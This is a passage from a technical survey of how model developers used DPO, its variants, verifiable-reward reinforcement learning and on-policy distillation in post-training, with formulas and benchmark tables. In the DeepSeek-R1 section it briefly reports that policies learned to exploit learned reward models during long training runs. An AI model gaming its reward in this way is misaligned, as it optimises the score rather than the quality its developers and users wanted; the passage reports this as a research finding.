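Nvidia made the largest change to the DPO loss among these developers. Its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how plain DPO on the 340-billion-parameter model made both the chosen and the rejected answers steadily less likely while the gap between them grew, even when the chosen answers were good. Long training also caused overfitting, so that a better MT-Bench score usually came with a worse score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Razin and colleagues analysed these problems on much smaller models several months later.

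Nvidia's first remedy was the same as Meta's, an SFT term on the chosen answer. It used a reward model to keep only examples with good chosen answers, then trained for one pass over 160,000 examples. It tried weights between 0.00001 and 0.001 for the SFT term, far below Meta's 0.2, but its $\beta$ was also small, between 0.0003 and 0.003. At the start of training, the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to each answer's log-probability has size $\beta/2$, or 0.0005 for $\beta = 0.001$. If the SFT term also uses total log-probabilities, its gradient is of similar size over much of the range Nvidia tried.

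The next stage used Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), which has the same initials as the unrelated Relative Preference Optimization. A program or model had ranked most of Nvidia's pairs, so a numerical reward $r^*$ was often available for both answers. DPO uses only their order and widens the gap for a pair of nearly equal answers as eagerly as for a pair of very different ones. RPO makes the implicit reward difference match the reward model's:

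$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathbb{D}\big[\beta g \,\big\|\, \eta\,(r^*(x,y_w) - r^*(x,y_l))\big]$$

The function $\mathbb{D}$ converts both sides to preference probabilities with the sigmoid and measures the KL divergence between them. Nvidia set the scale $\eta$ to 1. In the worked pair, $\beta g$ is 0.4, so the policy's implied probability is 0.60. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 0.2 higher than the rejected one, the target probability is 0.55, and RPO narrows the gap. If the reward difference is 3, the target is 0.95, and RPO keeps widening the gap.

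RPO is close to conservative DPO, which assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are reversed. With Nvidia's choice of $\mathbb{D}$, RPO has the same minimum as conservative DPO with a separate $\varepsilon$ for each pair, equal to one minus the reward model's probability. Nvidia lists conservative DPO, IPO, DNO, Distill DPO and BRAINn as related approaches. Academic ideas about preference strength therefore reached a very large model through RPO, although Nvidia doesn't state which of them it started from.

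Nvidia ran RPO three times on 300,000 examples. Each run used the previous run's result as both its starting point and its reference model. According to the closed form for the optimal policy, a run that reached its optimum would multiply an answer's probability by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so three such runs would equal one run with a third of the $\beta$. Real runs stop well short of the optimum, and small steps may be easier to control than one large one. Nvidia reports that the first run improved the model on all tasks and that the later runs improved it further, but it does not compare RPO with three more rounds of ordinary DPO.

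Nvidia used very little human labelling to make the pairs. It trained its reward model on 10,000 human-annotated examples, then used that model to judge answers from several intermediate models. For GSM8K and MATH questions, it compared answers with the known solution instead. For an earlier version of the data, Nvidia used a language model as judge, showing it each pair in both orders and keeping only consistent verdicts. Nvidia switched to the reward model because it was right on 87% of hard-to-separate chat pairs in a public test, compared with 54% for the language model.

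### Phi-4's single-token pairs

Microsoft trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, with the standard DPO loss but changed how it made the preference pairs. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes one round of SFT and two of DPO, the first using pairs generated by a new method called Pivotal Token Search.

It starts from the observation that a few tokens often decide whether a solution succeeds. In one example, GPT-4o had a 31% chance of solving a mathematics problem. In its solution it wrote the word "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, and its chance of success rose sharply. Soon afterwards it wrote "(a)", which had a probability of 0.12, and the chance fell again. If DPO used the whole solution as a chosen answer, it would reinforce "(a)" even though that token had made the solution worse. The effect would be especially strong because the gradient of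 a log-probability is larger for unlikely tokens.

To find such tokens, Microsoft's program did the following:

1. It estimated the chance of success at the start and end of a passage by sampling many continuations from each point and checking their final answers.
2. If the two estimates differed by more than a set threshold, it split the passage and repeated the test on each part.
3. It stopped when a part made little difference or consisted of one token, and kept the single tokens that changed the chance of success sharply.
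4. It built a pair with the text before that token as the prompt, a token that raises the chance of success as the chosen answer, and one that lowers it as the rejected answer.

The method needs questions with checkable answers. Microsoft used only those that the model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, because very easy and very hard questions rarely have pivotal tokens. A pivotal token often isn't a mistake. In one algebra problem, two ways of clearing fractions were equally valid, but the model reached the right answer more often after starting with one of them. The first round had about 250,000 pairs, just over half of them from multiple-choice questions.

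The second round used about 850,000 pairs of complete answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 itself. GPT-4o scored each answer for accuracy, style and detail. Microsoft usually chose the more accurate answer in each pair, and otherwise chose the one with the higher average of the three scores. Unlike Meta, Microsoft relied heavily on other models' answers in this round.

In DPO training, Meta excluded the tokens that every answer shares, and Microsoft trained only on the decisive token. Microsoft did this by changing how it prepared the data, which had a similar effect to previously published losses that weight tokens by importance.

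### Apple's committee and online reinforcement learning

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024) describes the models behind Apple Intelligence. After SFT, Apple trained some models with rejection sampling and others with DPO, IPO or online reinforcement learning. The best of these and the best models from earlier rounds formed what Apple called the "model committee". Annotators compared the committee's answers, and Apple used their judgements to update its reward model before training a new set of models.

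Apple named IPO as part of its training process, which is rare for a large company. It found that methods that learn from bad answers, namely online reinforcement learning, DPO and IPO, did more for reasoning skills such as mathematics, while rejection sampling was more effective for writing and following instructions. To combine these strengths, Apple sampled several answers to each prompt from every model in the committee and used the reward model to choose the best. The phone version, with about 3 billion parameters, was trained on more than a million such answers. DPO and IPO could therefore influence it even though its final training step was imitation.

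Apple's online algorithm, MDLOO, samples several answers to each prompt and weights each one by its reward minus the average reward of the others. With two answers, one correct (reward 1) and one wrong (reward 0), the weights are +1 and −1. A KL penalty limits how much the policy changes in each iteration. MDLOO needs no value model, and Apple found it more effective than PPO in Apple's own setting.

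Meta chose DPO and Apple chose MDLOO, an online algorithm, and both found that PPO performed worse than their chosen method. Neither published its comparison, so we can't tell from the reports whether MDLOO would have beaten DPO on Llama 3.

### What developers ran, credited and left out

In the table, "rounds" means rounds of preference training, and the last column covers changes to the DPO loss as well as variants that the developers cite.

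| Model | Preference training | Rounds | Variant used or cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | DPO | One | None |
| DeepSeek LLM | DPO | One | None |
| Nemotron-4 340B | DPO, then RPO | One of DPO, three of RPO | SFT term; RPO; cites IPO, conservative DPO, DNO, Distill DPO and BRAINn |
| Qwen2 | Offline DPO, then online DPO | One offline stage, then repeated online updates | None in the loss; Online Merging Optimizer |
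| Llama 3 | DPO | Six | SFT term, credited to Pang and Pal and their colleagues; masked formatting tokens |
| Apple's models | Rejection sampling, DPO, IPO and MDLOO | Several | IPO, for committee models |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO, then GRPO | One of DPO | None in the loss; Online Merging Optimizer |
| Phi-4 | DPO | Two | None in the loss; single-token pairs in the first round |

KTO, ORPO and SimPO are absent from the last column. Timing may partly explain the absence of ORPO and SimPO, which came out in March and May 2024, when some of these projects were well under way. The developers may also never have tried these methods, or tried them and seen no gain. Only the experiments on Qwen1.5 show that a lab's researchers had tested KTO, and those appeared in a separate paper about an optimizer.

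Credits can also mislead about which algorithms a lab used. Nvidia calls IPO a related approach, which doesn't mean its engineers ever trained a model with it. Shorter accounts can also leave out an algorithm that contributed. In its public announcement of the models, Apple credits the gains in instruction following to its two new algorithms, the committee method and MDLOO, but its full report shows that it trained some of the committee's members with DPO and IPO.

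## The move to online reinforcement learning and verifiable rewards

The programs that checked answers for Qwen2.5 produced preference pairs for DPO. Other developers used the results of such checks directly as rewards for reinforcement learning, first for mathematics and code in 2024 and later for agents that use tools. Several of them stopped using DPO during this shift.

### How a verifiable reward works

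Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the RLHF objective and puts a program in the place of the reward model. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, write the reward as

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and train the policy to maximise the average of $v$ minus the usual KL penalty. They set $\alpha$ to 10. Training repeats four steps:

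1. The current policy answers prompts that come with a known solution or a test.
2. A program checks each answer. It compares the final number with the solution, runs the code, or tests whether the text obeys an instruction such as a word limit.
3. Correct answers get the reward and all others get nothing.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes the tokens of rewarded answers more likely and those of the others less likely.

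The Tülu 3 team coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", but the method was already in use. Xu and colleagues had used test cases as the reward in their PPO experiments on APPS, and the Tülu 3 team cites earlier work that used verifiable rewards for mathematics.

Developers collect preference pairs to infer a reward they can't write down. If a program can compute the reward, comparisons add no information about correctness. The program can also score any answer the policy writes, including kinds of answer the policy never produced before training, whereas a stored label covers only the two answers compared.

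RLVR also reduces DPO's engineering advantage. RLVR needs no reward model and GRPO needs no value model, so combining them requires only the policy and the reference model, as DPO does. The remaining extra work is generating text during training. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, DPO took 10 hours and RLVR took 65 hours, on eight GPUs each.

### GRPO by hand

GRPO is one algorithm for step 4, but RLVR also works with others, such as PPO, which the Tülu 3 team used. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. PPO uses a value model, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the final reward at every token of an unfinished answer. Those predictions are hard to learn when the only reward comes at the end. GRPO has no value model and instead estimates the expected reward from a group of answers to the same prompt.

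A snapshot of the policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writes $G$ answers to one prompt, and each receives a reward $r_i$. The advantage of an answer is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in answer $i$ gets this advantage. Let $\rho_{i,t}$ be the probability of token $t$ under the policy in training divided by its probability under the snapshot. The update then increases

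$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

If the policy writes four answers and two are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update makes the tokens of the two correct answers more likely and those of the two wrong answers less likely, with equal weight on each answer.

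If only one of the four is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, the differences from the mean and the standard deviation are both zero, and the group provides no signal for updating the model. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes training that filters out such groups.

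The clip works as in PPO. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a correct answer contributes 1.2 to the sum whether it has become 1.2 or 1.5 times as likely, so raising its probability further does not increase the sum.

Researchers have since modified GRPO much as they modified DPO. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses a version called DAPO and omits the KL penalty to encourage exploration. Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, the lone correct answer above would get a weight of +0.75 instead of +1.73. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) presents the three methods as different ways of handling the standard deviation.

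### DeepSeek replaces DPO in 2024

DeepSeek trained its DeepSeek LLM of January 2024 with SFT and DPO. *DeepSeekMath* used GRPO in February, and according to *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024), the general model DeepSeek-V2 did too. DeepSeek therefore switched from DPO to GRPO several months before reasoning models became the industry's main goal.

*DeepSeekMath* gives some of the reasoning behind the move to online reinforcement learning. It describes each training method by where its answers come from, where its reward comes from, and how the reward weights each token's gradient. It classifies DPO as an offline method, trained on answers from the initial SFT model.

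To test whether the source of the training answers matters, DeepSeek trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to imitate correct answers. In one run, the SFT model wrote all the answers at the start, and in the other, the current policy kept writing new ones. The two runs performed about equally at first, but the run with new answers was clearly ahead later, when the policy no longer resembled the SFT model. GRPO did better still, which DeepSeek attributes to weights that reinforce good answers and penalise bad ones, whereas imitation ignores wrong answers. In this discussion, DeepSeek gives a reason to prefer new answers but reports no result for DPO, the method it gave up.

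GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 82.9% to 88.2% and on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%. Training made the model more consistent at problems it could already solve. When it answered each question many times, the majority answer was right more often than before, but the chance that at least one answer was right did not rise.

These early runs were not quite RLVR, because a reward model scored the answers. For *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek trained that model on answers that a rule had marked right or wrong. For *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, it trained a reward model on the compiler's data instead of using the compiler's verdict directly, because it considered the reward model more robust. Seven months later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it rejected learned reward models for reasoning tasks because the policy learned to exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning. By then the runs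 were much longer, which gave a policy more time to find a reward model's mistakes.

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, which it said was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. The announcement gave other developers a new target. OpenAI reported that o1's performance kept improving with more of this training, but it did not disclose the algorithm or the rewards.

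### Tülu 3 keeps DPO and adds RLVR

The Allen Institute for AI published Tülu 3 two months later, along with its data, code and failed experiments. The recipe has three stages, SFT, DPO and RLVR. The report shows unusually directly what a well-informed team thought of the DPO variants.

The team first compared algorithms on an early version of the 8-billion-parameter model, using UltraFeedback. The scores are averages over its benchmarks:

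| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model (start) | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 to 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Length-normalised DPO divides each answer's log-ratio by its length in tokens. In the worked pair, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +1 over 20 tokens and the rejected answer has −3 over 25, so the gap is $0.05 + 0.12 = 0.17$. With $\beta = 5$, Tülu 3's final value, the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.85) = 0.36$. Unlike SimPO, this loss keeps the reference model.

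Length-normalised DPO was the only method that beat the starting model, and the team used it for the released models. But they tried six configurations of it and only one or two of each other method, and its scores varied by more than ten points. Going from three passes over the data to one, with everything else fixed, raised its score from 53.4 to 57.3. The table is therefore weak evidence about SimPO as an algorithm. The SimPO paper still influenced Tülu 3. Lambert and colleagues credit it with finding settings that made length normalisation work, and credit Rafailov and colleagues with the idea.

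In a later comparison, PPO with a reward model scored slightly below DPO. PPO took 28 hours on two machines and DPO took 4 hours on one, so PPO used 14 times as much machine time. The team had not tuned the reward model and says that more work could have improved PPO. It chose DPO for preference tuning and kept PPO mainly for RLVR.

The RLVR stage for the smaller models used about 30,000 prompts, half from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH and half with instructions that a program can check. The 405-billion-parameter model trained only on the MATH problems, for 75 steps. Its scores after each stage were:

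| Test | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |

DPO made the model much better at chat but worse at MATH, and RLVR more than recovered the loss. The split was less clear in the smaller models. At 8 billion parameters, DPO raised MATH from 31.5 to 42.0 and RLVR added only 1.7 points, although it also raised GSM8K from 84.3 to 87.6. At 70 billion, RLVR improved the overall average by 0.1. On this evidence, RLVR was a useful last step in late 2024, but DPO still produced much of the improvement.

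The Tülu 3 team also tried online DPO for mathematics, using a reward model to judge newly generated pairs of answers. After 200,000 training episodes, GSM8K scores had improved little or not at all, and MATH scores had fallen. A few months later, Lanchantin and colleagues got a clear gain from online DPO, but they used a program to judge their mathematics pairs. The program's greater reliability may explain the difference, though the starting models also differed, since Tülu 3 had already been through DPO.

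### DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025, showed how much a model could improve through checkable rewards without SFT or any preference data. DeepSeek started from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3 and used two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for following the required format for the reasoning and answer. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, it wrote 5.3 million answers, about 20 times as many as InstructGPT generated in its PPO stage.

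During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew to thousands of tokens, and it began to check earlier steps and try problems again. Offline DPO probably would not have produced this change, because the model learned to write such solutions only during training, and pairs sampled from the starting model would have contained few of them.

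R1-Zero's outputs were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, in four stages, none of which used DPO. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the stages as SFT on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, GRPO, another round of SFT on filtered answers, and a final round of GRPO on reasoning and general prompts.

Alibaba gave up DPO more gradually, after using it for Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. Its May 2025 report on Qwen3 describes SFT on long worked solutions, then GRPO on problems with checkable answers, then more SFT that mixes in quick answers, and finally general reinforcement learning. The automatic checks that had sorted answers into DPO pairs for Qwen2.5 now supplied rewards.

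### What a program cannot check

A program can check a result against a known solution, but not whether a condolence letter sounds sincere or a refusal is needlessly rude. Honesty is only partly checkable, because a program that has the right answer can mark a false statement as wrong but can't check whether the model expressed enough doubt. People also disagree about good style, so there is no known solution to check it against.

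R1's development shows how little of this a model picks up from checkable rewards. In the table, "before the last stage" means after the second round of SFT:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the last stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

R1-Zero already had nearly all of the final model's ability on AIME, but it was a poor chat assistant. For the last stage, DeepSeek went back to using preference pairs, this time to train a reward model. DeepSeek-V3 scored each pair four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs in which the average scores differed by more than one point, and made sure the chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths. It trained a separate safety model on single answers labeled safe or unsafe,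 the kind of label that KTO uses.

The chat scores probably overstate the improvement, because DeepSeek-V3 judged the training pairs with the Arena-Hard prompt format. The reward model therefore learned a standard close to the benchmark's.

DeepSeek used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps because the model learned to exploit them in longer runs. *DeepSeek-R1* says that a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing, and calls scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks an open problem. Even on tasks that a program can check, the reward covers only what the program measures. R1-Zero lost no reward for mixing languages as long as its final answer was right. DeepSeek later added a reward for staying in the user's language, which slightly lowered performance.

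*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the conventional reward model with a judge that writes out its evaluation. For tasks that are hard to verify, the judge uses rubrics that list what a good answer should contain. The policy itself acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. DeepSeek says this gives robust scores with little human annotation. But a model that grades answers like its own may miss the kinds of errors it tends to make.

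### Specialists merged by distillation

Lambert and Timbers (2026) explain in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* that training one model on mathematics, code and agent tasks together eventually improves one skill at the expense of another. In their 2026 recipes, several developers therefore train a separate specialist for each domain, usually with SFT and then reinforcement learning, and add a stage that merges the specialists into one model. This also lets separate teams work in parallel.

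The merging method is on-policy distillation. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) defines the off-policy form as training on text the teacher writes. In the on-policy form, the student writes the text, and the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given to each next token. The student can then learn what to do after its own mistakes, which a teacher's text may never contain.

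*DeepSeek-V4* gives the loss for $N$ specialists $\pi_{E_i}$ with weights $w_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big)$$

Suppose there are two possible next tokens. The student gives each 50%, while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. The KL divergence is 0.51. If the student moves to 80% and 20%, the divergence falls to 0.04.

DPO's derivation started from the same kind of expression, but with a target distribution that nobody could compute. With distillation, a teacher model supplies the target token by token, so it needs no preference pairs.

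Earlier methods estimated the divergence from only the token that the student wrote. In the example, that estimate would be −0.59 for one token and +1.61 for the other, and only their average equals the true divergence. DeepSeek found this noise destabilising, so it compared the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000. It had more than ten teachers, and storing all their probabilities would have taken too much space, so it saved each teacher's last internal state and recomputed the probabilities from that.

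The six recipes below are from Lambert and Timbers' survey:

| Model | Developer | After the initial SFT |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo Flash V2 (January 2026) | Xiaomi | About six specialists, merged by on-policy distillation |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Moonshot AI | Joint reinforcement learning on text and images, including coding and agent tasks |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | Zhipu AI | Reinforcement learning for reasoning, then agents, then general use, with distillation across the stages |
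| DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) | DeepSeek | More than ten specialists, merged by on-policy distillation |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | Nvidia | More than ten specialists, merged in two rounds of on-policy distillation |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026) | Microsoft | Three specialist runs of reinforcement learning, SFT on their solutions, then a final run |

Lambert and Timbers credit MiMo Flash V2 with the first clear version of the method and stress that it isn't universal. DPO doesn't appear in any of the six summaries, but each is only a line or two long and could leave out a small preference stage.

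Smaller projects have also used the method. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) describes an agent whose teachers are text specialists for planning and choosing tools, and vision specialists for decisions that depend on an image. Each decision has one matching teacher.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distill What You Trust* that assigning one teacher to each example is a weak point, because it requires a domain label, which mixed training data often lacks, and because the expertise needed can change partway through an answer. They weight the teachers at every token, using how far each one's predictions move from those of a shared reference model. A specialist's predictions tend to move further on prompts from its own domain. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) raises the concern that a merged model can match its teachers on familiar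 tasks but generalise less well.

### Did evidence against DPO cause the move?

The experiments on DPO give only a weak reason to stop using it for chat models. PPO beat DPO by an average of less than one point in Ivison and colleagues' tests, and had no lead in the Tülu 3 comparison. A developer that wanted a pleasant general assistant in 2024 had good reason to stay with DPO, as Meta did.

DeepSeek is the best example for the view that labs left DPO because online training worked better, rather than because they shifted to verifiable rewards. It stopped using DPO in early 2024, before OpenAI released o1, and published evidence that training on newly generated answers works better than training on stored ones. But that evidence came from mathematics, where verifiable rewards were already coming into use.

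The change of goal seems to have mattered more. Long reasoning requires a model to find solutions it could hardly write at the start of training, and an agent's work ends in a result that can often be checked in its environment. Both kinds of task suit online training with computed rewards. The evidence about stored data explains why the labs could not simply apply offline DPO and its variants to these tasks.

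This doesn't fully explain why some developers also stopped using DPO for style and helpfulness, where preference pairs are still useful. A likely reason is that a lab already running reinforcement learning for mathematics and code can add a reward model for general prompts to the same system, as DeepSeek did for R1. A separate DPO stage then saves less work than it used to. Other developers still kept one.

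The reports also don't show that the DPO loss itself was inadequate for reasoning. Online DPO matched GRPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics experiments. But those experiments started from a model that could already solve nearly half of the Math500 problems, so it is unclear whether online DPO would also have matched GRPO over 10,400 steps from a raw pretrained model like R1-Zero's.

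## Preference training in model reports of 2025 and 2026

Developers kept using DPO after reinforcement learning became the main stage of post-training. In 2025 and 2026, DPO appears mostly in small, regional and specialist models, usually as a short stage before or after reinforcement learning. Their developers mostly took single ideas from the academic variants, such as length normalisation or an SFT term, and added them to DPO, seldom adopting a variant's complete loss.

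### Where the preference stage sits

Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds, each with SFT followed by DPO. *The Llama 4 herd*, Meta's announcement of April 2025, describes light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO to fix corner cases in answer quality. Meta explained that SFT and DPO can constrain a model too much, so that it explores less during reinforcement learning and ends up less accurate, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics. Meta published no scores comparing the model with and without the DPO stage.

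The concern makes sense because reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy sometimes writes. If the policy finds a correct solution in 1% of its attempts, a group of 16 answers contains at least one correct solution about 15% of the time. If earlier training has cut the 1% to 0.1%, fewer than 2% of groups contain one, and GRPO learns nothing from the others.

Most other developers still put the preference stage first. The table lists models by size.

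| Model | Parameters | Place of the preference stage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | 400 billion | After online reinforcement learning |
| Thomson 1.0 Large (August 2026) | 397 billion | Before two stages of reinforcement learning |
| Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium (May 2026) | 123 billion | Last stage, with no reinforcement learning before it |
| Olmo 3 (November 2025) | 7 and 32 billion | Between SFT and reinforcement learning |
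| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni (April 2026) | About 30 billion | After SFT, before four stages of reinforcement learning |
| Ministral 3 (January 2026) | 3, 8 and 14 billion | After SFT in the chat models, after GRPO in the reasoning models |
| LFM2 (November 2025) | Up to 8 billion | Before a final stage of RLVR |
| SmolLM3 (July 2025) | 3 billion | After SFT, with no reinforcement learning |

Only the first two models in the table approach the size of a leading lab's largest. Thomson Reuters, the news and information company, adapted its model from Alibaba's open Qwen3.5. Meta is the only company in the table that pretrained a model of this size itself, and it described its DPO stage as light.

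### Ministral 3 and its two-sided loss

Mistral used offline DPO for Mixtral in 2023. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of small models trained with online DPO instead, which Mistral credits to a 2024 paper by Shangmin Guo and colleagues. Mistral abbreviates online DPO to ODPO, which is also the usual abbreviation for an unrelated variant, DPO with an offset.

For each prompt, the current policy writes two answers. A pairwise reward model reads the conversation and both answers and estimates the probability $p$ that the first is better. Ordinary DPO would round this estimate to a verdict and treat a 55% favourite like a 95% favourite. Mistral uses both possible verdicts and weights each by its probability. If $g$ is the gap between the log-ratios of the first and the second answer, such a loss has the form

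$$-p\,\log\sigma(\beta g) \;-\; (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-\beta g)$$

The first term pushes the first answer up and the second down, and the other term does the opposite. They balance where $\sigma(\beta g) = p$, which means that the policy's implied preference is exactly as strong as the reward model's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two-sided loss behaves as follows:

| Reward model's probability $p$ | Gap at which training stops widening it | First push, compared with a fixed label |
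|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 55% | 2 | 10% |
| 75% | 11 | 50% |
| 95% | 29 | 90% |

This is conservative DPO with a separate error rate for each pair, and it has the same minimum as Nvidia's RPO. Mistral gets $p$ directly from a model that compares the two answers, whereas Nvidia calculated it from two separate scores.

The loss works only if the reward model's probabilities match how often it is right. A model that assigns 95% probability to its choices but is right 70% of the time would still push training too hard toward them, so Mistral adjusts the model's temperature, a setting that spreads or sharpens its probabilities. Mistral also rescales the loss to make training less sensitive to $\beta$, which in ordinary DPO changes both the size of each step and the strength of the penalty.

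Small models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly. The online procedure marks any such answer as the loser, so the policy learns directly from its own loops. A stored data set would contain few such loops unless the same model had written it. Mistral also lets the policy run tools while it writes, which improved its tool use. For the reasoning models, the procedure removes the chain of thought before the reward model scores the answer.

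Mistral found that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than SFT or offline DPO. Reasoning training had left the models weaker in conversation, and running online DPO after GRPO substantially improved the 14- and 8-billion-parameter versions on chat benchmarks. The 3-billion-parameter version did not improve significantly on public benchmarks, but Mistral released it because it did better in the company's own human evaluations.

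During SFT, the Ministral models learn from the probabilities of a larger teacher model, Mistral Medium 3. Mistral compared a version that had only been through SFT with one that had also been through preference training, and the second was always a substantially better teacher. The advantage remained after the student's own preference training. *Ministral 3* does not name the algorithm that Mistral used on the teacher, but the result suggests that a large model's preference training can improve smaller models that never train on its preference data.

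### Phoenix-VL: the same method at 123 billion parameters

Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX), which serves police and other public safety bodies, worked with Mistral to adapt Mistral Medium 3.1 to local law, languages and culture. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes online DPO as the last training stage, run on 5 billion tokens after SFT and further training on Singaporean material. It credits the method to the Ministral 3 team.

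HTX and Mistral train Phoenix-VL with two DPO variants side by side. They apply the two-sided loss to new pairs sampled from the current policy. For stored answers that have already been ranked, they use conservative DPO in the form that Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed in 2023. Human annotators ranked answers by language quality, succinctness, clarity, formatting, creativity, instruction following and harmlessness.

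The team stopped training early because its measurements had levelled off. Afterwards the model got stuck in endless generation in 3.8% of cases and scored 62.4% on Arena-Hard v2. HTX and Mistral call the improvements meaningful but don't report the corresponding scores from before this stage. There is therefore stronger evidence that a developer chose online DPO at this size than that it works at this size.

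### Thomson: DPO as a cheaper start for reinforcement learning

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, give the most detailed recent account of why one would run DPO before reinforcement learning. Thomson Reuters wanted a model for legal, tax and journalistic work. Reinforcement learning could teach it the right behaviour, but at a high price. Things like the model's name or the format of an answer are cheaper to specify with stored pairs than to discover by trial and error. SFT would be another cheap start, but in their tests plain SFT quickly damaged general abilities, while DPO was much less harmful. They therefore skipped a separate SFT stage and put an SFT term into the DPO loss:

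$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\tfrac{\Delta_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w)}{|y_w|} - \tfrac{\Delta_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\Big]\Big) \;-\; \alpha_c\,\tfrac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The first part is length-normalised DPO, which Chen and colleagues credit to SimPO and Tülu 3. The weight $\alpha_c$ is large for data sets whose prompts have one correct answer in a strict format, and small or zero for those on style, helpfulness and refusals, where many answers are acceptable.

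This choice also determines how well the loss prevents likelihood displacement. For the worked pair with Tülu 3's $\beta$ of 5, the starting log-probabilities of −40 and −38 give a loss of 1.09 for $\alpha_c = 0.2$ and 2.69 for $\alpha_c = 1$. Suppose both answers then become less likely, at −45 and −47. With $\alpha_c = 0.2$, the loss falls to 0.91, so the small weight only weakens the incentive for displacement. With $\alpha_c = 1$, the loss rises slightly to 2.71, so displacement is penalized for this pair.

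The first of two DPO stages used a broad mixture of data, including mathematics, safety, several languages and questions generated from the company's legal documents. For the general part, several open models answered each prompt and a judge ranked the answers. The best answer was the chosen one, and the second-best was the rejected one. If the model in training ranked third or lower, its own answer was the rejected one instead, which kept some of the pairs on-policy.

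Chen and colleagues then searched for the best proportions of the data sets, testing many mixtures on a small model and fewer on the large one. The final mixture had a combined score of 0.70, compared with 0.20 for proportions set by hand. The best mixture for the small model would have done worse on the large model than the hand-set proportions. Developers therefore can't assume that data settings found on small models, which most academic experiments use, will work on large ones.

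The effects of the first stage on the model were mixed:

| Area | Relative change after the first DPO stage |
|---|---|
| Multilingual ability | +9.1% |
| Summarisation in the target fields | +5.6% |
| General reasoning | +5.1% |
| Safety and values | +4.5% |
| Coding | −2.9% |
| Writing | −3.3% |

These figures combine the effects of the loss and the carefully chosen data, so they cannot show how much length normalisation or the SFT term contributed.

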